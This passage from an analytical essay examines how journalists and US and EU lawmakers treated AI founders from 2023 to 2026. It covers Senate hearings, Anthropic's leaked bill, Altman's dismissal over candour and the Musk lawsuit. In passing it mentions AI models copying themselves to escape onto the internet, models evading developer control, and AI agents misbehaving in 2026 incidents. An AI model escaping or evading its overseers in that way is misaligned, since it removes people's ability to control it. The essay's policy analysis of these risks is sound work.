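| Absent critics | Does it leave out informed people who doubt the founder? | Too short to tell | No |

The sentence about Altman sounds admiring but is only weakly heroic. "Titan" describes his power rather than his character, the company gets the credit for releasing the bot, and the image of him riding a wave implies that he didn't create it. A program that counts positive words could easily miss the difference between admiring and heroic language.

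Holmes's profile almost certainly has the first three features, largely because of the tributes from her former professor and Henry Kissinger. The professor counts as a colleague because he worked for Theranos, but he appeared mainly to praise her. The profile also included a critic, but readers could easily discount him because he was a consultant to a competitor. Coders should therefore record whether a profile includes a critic, what the critic knows, and whom the critic works for.

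Omissions are harder to code than what an article includes, because coders can see that an article on AlphaGo has left out David Silver only if they know who did the research. They would need a list of each project's leading contributors before they started. Two people should code every article separately. A sample of profiles alone would be too flattering, so it would be better to take all the coverage of, say, a dozen product launches, including some by companies with hired chief executives, and see how often the five features occur together. A language model could do a first pass, but people would have to check the results, because when Piper and Pearman compared the keywords their two models had chosen, the rankings agreed only weakly to moderately.

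### Relaying what executives say

Much of the reporting on AI founders consists of short articles about something one of them has said, rather than profiles. In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, freelance technology reporter Karl Bode calls this "CEO said a thing!" journalism, meaning articles that repeat an executive's claim without context, correction or an expert's opinion on whether it is true. He objects that Musk and Altman take sole credit for their companies' achievements in such articles, while readers almost never hear about the engineers.

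The articles also leave out the founder's record. In *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*, an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, host Paris Marx cited reports on Musk's plans for the Moon and Mars that don't mention his earlier forecasts that people would already be there. This omission also matters for safety claims, because a speaker's past false assurances and false alarms are the easiest way to judge how far to trust the next claim.

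Bode and Marx offer several explanations for flattering coverage. Wealthy owners like flattering stories about wealthy people, and articles that attract clicks earn advertising money whether or not they are accurate. Executives give interviews to reporters who won't press them. Marx adds that some reporters want to believe in the technology, while others are afraid of scoffing at the one promise that comes true. These are insiders' hunches, and neither Bode nor Marx counted how common such coverage is. Bode admits that established magazines also publish critical reporting, such as the long New Yorker investigation on which Bode's case against Altman rests.

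As director of the Reuters Institute, Nielsen wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporting on AI tends to follow industry sources and "often takes claims at face value".

Technology journalists whom Brennen's team interviewed in Britain blamed their working conditions for their reliance on familiar subjects and sources. One received at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some had to meet traffic targets, which pushed them towards familiar subjects. Developing a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quotation, so, as one put it, once you find someone who speaks well "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Some reporters strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. A few admitted reusing quotations from other outlets, which helps explain how one remark by a founder can appear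 in dozens of outlets within a day.

Reporters can also defend these articles as newsworthy. When a founder has the power to release or delay a model, what he says he will do is news, and it would be odd to describe OpenAI's plans without mentioning its chief executive. Publishing a warning or promise also puts it on record, so others can hold the company to it later.

Access to a founder doesn't reliably protect a reporter from being misled. Fortune's reporter had plenty of access to Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes and was misled, while the Wall Street Journal's reporter relied on former employees and got the story right. Among the articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, drawbacks dominated in 56% of the 32 that cited a company's former employees, compared with 30% of the 155 that cited someone from a company or business. Former employees can have grudges, and reporters may look for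 them only when they already suspect something. But even a reporter with no contacts and only an hour can look up what the founder predicted two years ago and report whether it happened.

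## AI founders before lawmakers, 2023–2026

Lawmakers can put a founder under oath, demand documents and turn what they learn into law, so they don't have to rely on press coverage as much as the public does. Transcripts show how senators spoke to AI founders. Comparing the founders' requests with what governments then did gives a rough test of whether the founders' standing made a difference.

### Altman's testimony in May 2023

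On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. CNN (2023) described him as the face of the new AI products, "perhaps more than any other single figure". The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and a critic of the industry. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) contains the exchanges.

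Altman assured lawmakers that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it, and that the model refused harmful requests more often than any comparable model in wide use. He also warned that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had unemployment in mind. Altman replied about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a public statement that named the risk as extinction.

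John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific rules. Altman proposed three:

1. A new agency would license any AI work above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether models met the standards.

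Altman's call for licensing went against OpenAI's interest less than it seemed to. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for much more powerful future systems. He did say that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that rules shouldn't hold back small companies. Marcus still warned that rules could be so expensive that only the big companies could follow them.

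### Deference and doubt

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, called the hearing historic because he couldn't remember large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. That answer is about the most reassuring one a founder can give to a listener who suspects reporting bias, and it adds the element of sacrifice found in heroic profiles.

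Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat who had met Altman privately, called him "a bit of a unicorn" and found his values "so compelling". Even Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting beside him. But Altman could be sincere and still be wrong about whether six months of testing was enough.

Other senators were less impressed. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that regulators usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked scientific expertise. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reported that ChatGPT had written a tweet sending voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and pressed Altman on paying musicians.

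Senators deferred mostly to Altman's character and his willingness to accept rules, and there is little sign that he made them want to regulate. Several of the 13 who spoke already had a reason to, because Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, argued for licences by comparing AI with nuclear power plants, and was baffled when IBM's Montgomery said she didn't think a new agency was necessary.

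Hawley is the senator most likely to have changed his mind. In May 2023 he doubted that an agency would work, but in September he and Blumenthal published a framework for AI legislation that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. It also kept Hawley's idea of letting people sue. Between May and September, their subcommittee heard Dario Amodei warn that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both eminent academics, testified about the dangers at the same hearing, so nobody can separate the founder's influence from theirs.

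Senators are usually polite to witnesses who come voluntarily, so praise at a hearing is weak evidence of trust. Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators suggest a better method. Researchers could send legislators the same safety claim, attributed to a famous founder, a little-known executive or a government inspector, and ask how much they believe it.

### What OpenAI had asked for in Brussels

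Altman was calling for regulation in public, but his company had been asking European officials for less of it. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried that the planned AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency and human oversight. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself.

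The paper described OpenAI's precautions at length and called its approach "industry-leading". It appeared to suggest that these measures were enough to avoid the label, which would replace an outside check with the company's own assurance of safety. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, read it as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version without that amendment and without earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. That version gave makers of the most powerful models a shorter list of duties. The law the EU adopted in 2024 kept a separate category for general-purpose models and added stricter duties for the most capable.

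OpenAI largely got its way, but this is weak evidence that Altman's standing helped. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same thing, and the meetings Perrigo describes involved OpenAI staff. The company's two positions weren't flatly contradictory, since Brussels was proposing to regulate products already in use and Altman wanted licences mainly for future ones. Still, senators who heard only his testimony would have overestimated how much regulation OpenAI was ready to accept. Later that May he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, then took the remark back.

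### A closed forum and a public conversation

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, brought Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, along with academics and trade unionists, to a forum with more than 60 senators. Schumer asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Musk told reporters afterwards that the industry needed a referee.

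The forum excluded the press and the public. Hawley stayed away and compared it to a cocktail party for big technology companies. Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether the founders persuaded anyone. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development but did not propose a licensing agency.

Britain offers a better case for founders' influence. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later he announced a summit on AI safety. The three men may have changed his mind, but other people gave the same warning that spring, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak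 freely.

Sunak's better-known encounter with a founder mattered less. On 2 November, as the summit ended, he interviewed Musk on stage in London, and Musk predicted that AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary. By then governments had already signed the summit's declaration and Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, so the interview affected neither decision, though it showed a prime minister deferring to a celebrity. The institute gave Britain an outside check, but companies cooperated with it voluntarily, and Sunak left office in 2024 without a law to compel them.

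### Altman's return in May 2025

Two years after his first hearing, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, now under Republican control, at a hearing about beating China in AI. The official record, the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), includes the opening speech by the chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, who attacked European-style rules and praised the light regulation of the early internet. Altman was the first witness to speak. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he said Cruz had inspired him to leave his script. He described staying up all night as a boy, learning to program in an attic in St. Louis, and connected that experience directly to founding OpenAI.

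Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, according to a machine transcript from the note-taking app Coconote. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. The question was loaded, but the licence Altman had proposed in 2023 was a form of prior approval. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed technical standards from NIST, the federal standards agency. Microsoft's president and the heads of two hardware and computing firms said yes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) gives Altman's answer as "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

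Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, called the senators "largely friendly and deferential". Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about killer robots "knowing that you guys are behind the wheel". Two of the four people he was addressing had not founded their companies, so his remark didn't express trust in founders specifically. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, was more sceptical. She questioned Altman about OpenAI's reorganisation and whether it would honour its charter, according to *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2025).

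Sam Altman received a warm welcome for asking for licences in 2023 and for opposing them in 2025. Both times, he agreed with the person chairing the hearing. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. After the 2025 hearing, Cruz pointed out that all four witnesses had agreed that heavy regulation would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Cruz already held that view before the hearing, so Altman's testimony gave him support to cite but didn't change his mind.

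Cruz had also heard a warning from Musk, a founder his party then admired. On Cruz's podcast earlier that year, he asked Musk how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and Musk said 10% to 20%. Cruz kept arguing for light regulation, perhaps because he did not believe Musk or because he thought Chinese AI was the greater danger.

Hawley and Blumenthal moved the opposite way from Altman. In September 2025 they introduced a bill to bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Altman may have helped to persuade them in 2023, but they still supported the idea after he no longer did.

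### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

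The draft provided for outside evaluators. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Facebook had a similar arrangement with the firm that approved its privacy controls. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that the evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

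Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to ban a model. The court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's, and would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

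Hashim gave the draft credit for its rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. Anthropic had not clearly contradicted itself, since its spokesperson said the bill followed a policy framework the company had been promoting since June. But the text conflicted with the company's reputation. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that a laboratory long seen as the promoter of safety was now on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

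Anyone can read a bill and work out whom it protects, so Anthropic's critics did not need access to its laboratory. The leaked draft let people who had thought of Anthropic as the careful company compare that image with what it wanted Congress to enact. Without the leak, only lawmakers and their staff would have seen the draft.

### The bills of December 2026

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

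| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability when a model does unintended harm to others |

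None of these bills would make a company's word the final check on whether its model is safe. The MONITOR Act would require something close to the licence that Altman requested in 2023, and it includes the prior approval that he called disastrous in 2025. All three bills also differ sharply from Anthropic's draft of a few weeks earlier. If lawmakers had been deferring to Anthropic as the expert on safety, their bills would probably have moved towards its proposal.

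Even so, the bills show only that their sponsors don't want to depend on founders' assurances, not that they distrust founders. Senators could want government inspectors because they believe Amodei's warnings about dangerous AI, or because they think his assurances are worthless.

### What founders asked for and what they got

Founders' requests can be set against the results, although the comparison needs care.

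| Who asked | Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | The EU should not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | The EU created a separate category |
| Altman, May 2023 | A US agency to license the most capable models | Congress had not created one |
| Musk, August 2024 | A California bill, SB 1047, requiring safety plans and letting the state sue over catastrophes | The governor vetoed it |
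| Altman, May 2025 | No federal approval before release | Congress had not required it |
| Amodei, June 2025 | No ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill, 99–1 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | A milder California bill, SB 53, requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | It became law that month |

Founders mostly failed when they asked for strict rules and mostly succeeded when they asked for light rules or none. But Congress passes few of the bills its members introduce, so someone who asks it to do nothing will usually succeed, whether or not anybody listened. Founders also disagreed with one another. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Musk supported it, so one of them was bound to win.

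Amodei's success in 2025 is less impressive given that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to the ban on state laws. SB 53 is a better example of a company helping a rule become law, though the California legislature had passed a stronger bill the year before without Anthropic's full support. SB 53 also fines large developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them a reason not to make the assurances that a trusting public is least able to check.

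Money is a rival explanation that fits some of these events better than others. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, a tiny sum for Washington, so its own spending can hardly explain Altman's reception that May. It spent about $1.76 million in 2024, before he returned to argue against approval. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later helped to fund a campaign group that opposed strict AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that favoured safeguards. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and the pro-safety groups did well.

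Competition with China explains the change between the two hearings better than anything Altman did. In 2023 senators mentioned China mostly as a complication, and Blumenthal used it to argue against a pause in AI development. By 2025 competition with China was the theme of the hearing's title, and President Trump had already revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Musk had a White House role at the time and had warned about AI for more than a decade, but the administration still loosened the rules.

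Hashim attributes the renewed interest in strict laws to events in the summer of 2026, when AI agents misbehaved in several well-publicised incidents and employees of AI companies warned of disaster. Neither the incidents nor the warnings depended on a founder's reputation. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, issues voters can care about without having heard of Altman or Amodei. The new majority takes over in January 2027, and any law it passes will still need Trump's signature.

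## Sam Altman's dismissal and the dispute over his honesty, 2023–2026

Six months after senators praised Sam Altman's sincerity, OpenAI's board dismissed him for not being candid. He returned as chief executive within five days. His accusers had worked with him and could ask for documents, while most people following the dispute knew him only from the news.

### A reputation older than ChatGPT

Altman left Stanford University in 2005 to start Loopt, a phone service that showed people where their friends were. It was one of the first companies Paul Graham backed through Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups money and advice in return for shares. In 2009 a magazine asked Graham to name the five most interesting founders of the previous 30 years, and his list included Altman, then in his early twenties, along with Steve Jobs and the founders of Google. Graham wrote that on questions of strategy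 or ambition he asked himself what Altman would do.

Loopt never caught on, and it sold in 2012 for about $43 million, not much more than investors had put in. Graham was praising Altman's character rather than his results, and as an investor he had a stake in Altman's success. In 2014 he chose Altman to run Y Combinator. When Altman helped found OpenAI the next year, he was well known in Silicon Valley for judging companies and raising money, but he had no record in AI research.

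ChatGPT made Altman widely famous. New York Magazine published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), though the subheading asked what anyone knew about him. Even when reporting his dismissal for AP, O'Brien (2023) gave him personal credit for the product, writing that he had "catapulted ChatGPT to global fame".

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's founders had given its board the power to do this. A nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Altman and Greg Brockman held two of the six seats. The other four belonged to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. These four could demand evidence for anything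 Altman told them.

On 17 November 2023, the board announced Altman's removal. Its statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily, and Brockman resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Talks over the weekend failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. On Monday employees published a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal on Friday and now said he regretted it.

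By Tuesday night the two sides had agreed on Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Toner and McCauley left. Two weeks later *Time* named Altman its CEO of the Year.

### What the directors had seen

The directors gave the public no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated. Toner gave several in a podcast interview in May 2024. Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events.

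| Toner's allegation | What else is known |
|---|---|
| Altman didn't tell the board before releasing ChatGPT, and directors learned of it on Twitter | OpenAI presented the launch as a research preview, and its size surprised the company |
| He didn't tell the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund | He was the legal owner until 2024. OpenAI called this a temporary arrangement and said he had no financial interest in the fund |
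| He gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes | Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, reported one instance in 2025. Altman said a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three GPT-4 features, and Toner found it had approved one |
| He lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic | Altman apologised for not handling a dispute with a director with more grace, but did not admit lying |

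The allegation about the safety panel bears most directly on whether to believe OpenAI's assurances. If Hagey's account is right, Altman gave his directors a safety assurance that was two-thirds wrong, and they found out because one of them asked for the paperwork. The account doesn't establish that he knew it was wrong, and he could have misled the board without lying if he was repeating what a colleague had told him.

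The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and gave Altman his board seat back. The firm concluded that the old board acted within its authority after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

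OpenAI has often relied on that last finding. When Toner gave her interview, the board's new chair, Bret Taylor, cited the finding and noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. But a director who thinks the chief executive misreports safety approvals has a serious reason to doubt what the company says about safety, even without a complaint about any particular product. OpenAI also commissioned the review and decided how much of it to publish, so the review wasn't an outside check.

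### Why the board lost the argument

The employees' letter complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their accusation. An AP report in the Santa Monica Daily Press, *OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company*, called Altman's exit "mostly unexplained". Shear further weakened the board's case when he said publicly that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, the reason most likely to have won public support.

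The board did have written evidence. Sutskever later testified that he had written a memo to the directors describing "a consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. Hagey reported that much of the material came from Murati, whom the board had put in charge after dismissing Altman. Publishing it would have exposed her as a source. She then signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

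People who hear an accusation without details judge it mostly by what they already think of the accused, and in 2023 most people who had heard of Altman had heard good things. The Theranos case suggests that the lack of details weakened the accusation against him more than his fame did. Elizabeth Holmes was at least as celebrated in her field as Altman was in his, but the Wall Street Journal still ruined her reputation by reporting how many tests ran on her machine and which results disagreed.

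Neither explanation accounts very well for the employees' support for Altman, since they knew him from work and did not need magazine profiles to judge him. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without him. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could threaten to leave at little risk. A little-known chief executive with the same investors and the same pending share sale might also have been reinstated.

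The board's silence can't explain why Altman has kept his job since, because his accusers have now made specific allegations. By the time they did, different people were deciding whether he stayed. Olson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the nonprofit's new directors are pressing harder for returns to investors, and sees little chance of another sudden dismissal.

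### Hero talk on LinkedIn and X

Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, studied posts about the episode. About a month after Altman's return, they searched for his name on LinkedIn, where people build professional reputations, and collected 1,900 posts. They mapped which hashtags appeared together and read ten posts from each main cluster, along with the 50 posts tagging Altman that had drawn the most reactions.

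X had stopped giving researchers access to its data, so they collected posts from a list of people instead. They found 101 organisations through Google searches for phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI harms", then looked for three people with X accounts at each, mostly executives and managers. Of the roughly 1,700 posts they collected, about 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI, and from these they read the most liked posts by the most prominent accounts.

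On LinkedIn, Stanusch and Rogers found what they call *techno-hagiography*, writing about technologists in the style of saints' lives. Posts described Altman as a lone genius and a victorious hero, and one likened him to Hercules. The board had accused Altman of misleading it, and some in the industry took this as a reason for the industry to regulate itself. In other posts, people argued that governments were not competent to regulate AI and that the industry should strengthen its own governance to prevent another such upheaval. Stanusch and Rogers call this *preclusion*, in which an industry admits to a problem and presents itself as best placed to solve it.

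Opinion on X was more divided. Some posts demanded urgent government regulation or criticised the dominance of white men in the industry.

Stanusch and Rogers don't report what share of the posts was admiring, and they collected none from before the dismissal, so their study can't show whether the crisis made people more likely to portray Altman as a hero. "Industry" is also a loose label for the LinkedIn sample, which included anyone who mentioned him. Recruiters, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and people advertising courses used the news to promote themselves, and praising a famous boss on a networking site may reflect the writer's ambitions more than their trust. The study also didn't measure what readers of the posts came to believe about OpenAI's safety.

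### The 2024 departures and the exit agreements

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had much more to do and was committed to doing it.

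Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the fifth it was promised. The promise was unusually specific for an AI company. OpenAI could have settled whether it had kept the promise by publishing a single figure, but it didn't.

A few days after the resignations, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed why so few former employees criticised OpenAI. The company asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. He argued against his own interest more clearly than any founder in the dispute did.

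Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back earned shares and carried Altman's signature. It is unknown whether he had read them, and chief executives do sign documents their lawyers have drafted. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises.

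Much of the silence from OpenAI's former employees turned out to be very weak evidence for its safety claims, because the company had put them at financial risk if they spoke out. Before this came to light, someone judging those claims might reasonably have been reassured by how little former employees complained.

### The New Yorker's investigation

On 6 April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It ran to 16,000 words (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, 2026) and, according to AI Directory, drew on conversations with more than 100 people who knew about his conduct. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation described memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Farrow and Marantz called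 these memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

Sutskever and Amodei now run rival companies, but they compiled the memos while they were at OpenAI, so the memos are less open to suspicion of bias than anything the two say today. The memos are good evidence that senior colleagues distrusted Altman long before it was commercially useful to say so. Most of the specific deceptions they describe remain allegations.

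The number of critical accounts can also mislead. The New Republic observed that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* had already given a similar account. Much of what the books, the magazine and the later court case contained came from the same few people, chiefly Toner, Sutskever and Murati, so an accusation that appears in four places may not have four independent sources.

Altman answered in a blog post a few days later, after someone had thrown a petrol bomb at his home. Prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder. In the post, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" (Axios, *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story*, 2026). When the press makes one person stand for a whole technology, that person can attract anger at it as well as admiration.

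### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a business on top of the nonprofit. He wanted the court to remove both men and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, had left after failing to get control of it, and was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, his own company (Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

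The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Boils Down to Believability*, 2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination of Altman by asking "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. According to the Daily Journal, he also said that he typically told the truth but had told the occasional lie.

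Molo listed four people who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley (The Mendocino Voice). Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor" and to his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman attributed his dismissal to misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had invested (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Altman had told senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but a chief executive can gain from a company's contracts without owning shares in it.

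Testimony under oath deserves more weight than a podcast interview because witnesses who lie risk prosecution. But this testimony came from witnesses Musk's side chose to emphasize, and it was about whether they had felt deceived. Altman's denial was also under oath.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find, unanimously, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it, adopted it at once and dismissed both claims as untimely. The jury did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff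 (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission or whether Altman had lied to anyone. The verdict does count against Musk's complaint that OpenAI had withheld information from him. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, went further, calling the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

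### How newspapers framed the trial

Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, an opinion piece for the news site Truthout, criticised coverage of the lawsuit, drawing examples from 104 articles in an archive of major American newspapers. Reporters regularly called Musk and Altman "titans" and the case a "blockbuster". They described the two men's personalities, power struggles and courtroom clothes. The Wall Street Journal said that the weeks ahead would define Altman's legacy, and the New York Times valued the trial as a close look at two men under pressure who were worth a combined $670 billion.

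Roth argues that this turned AI into a contest between rich rivals and left out the people it would affect. He found a rare exception in a New York Times report that quoted Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, on how little American law regulates the technology. Roth doesn't say how many of the 104 articles used each kind of framing, so his piece is less systematic than that number suggests. He is also an editor at Project Censored, a media watchdog, and the piece recommends its guide for journalists. Another reader of the same articles might have picked milder examples.

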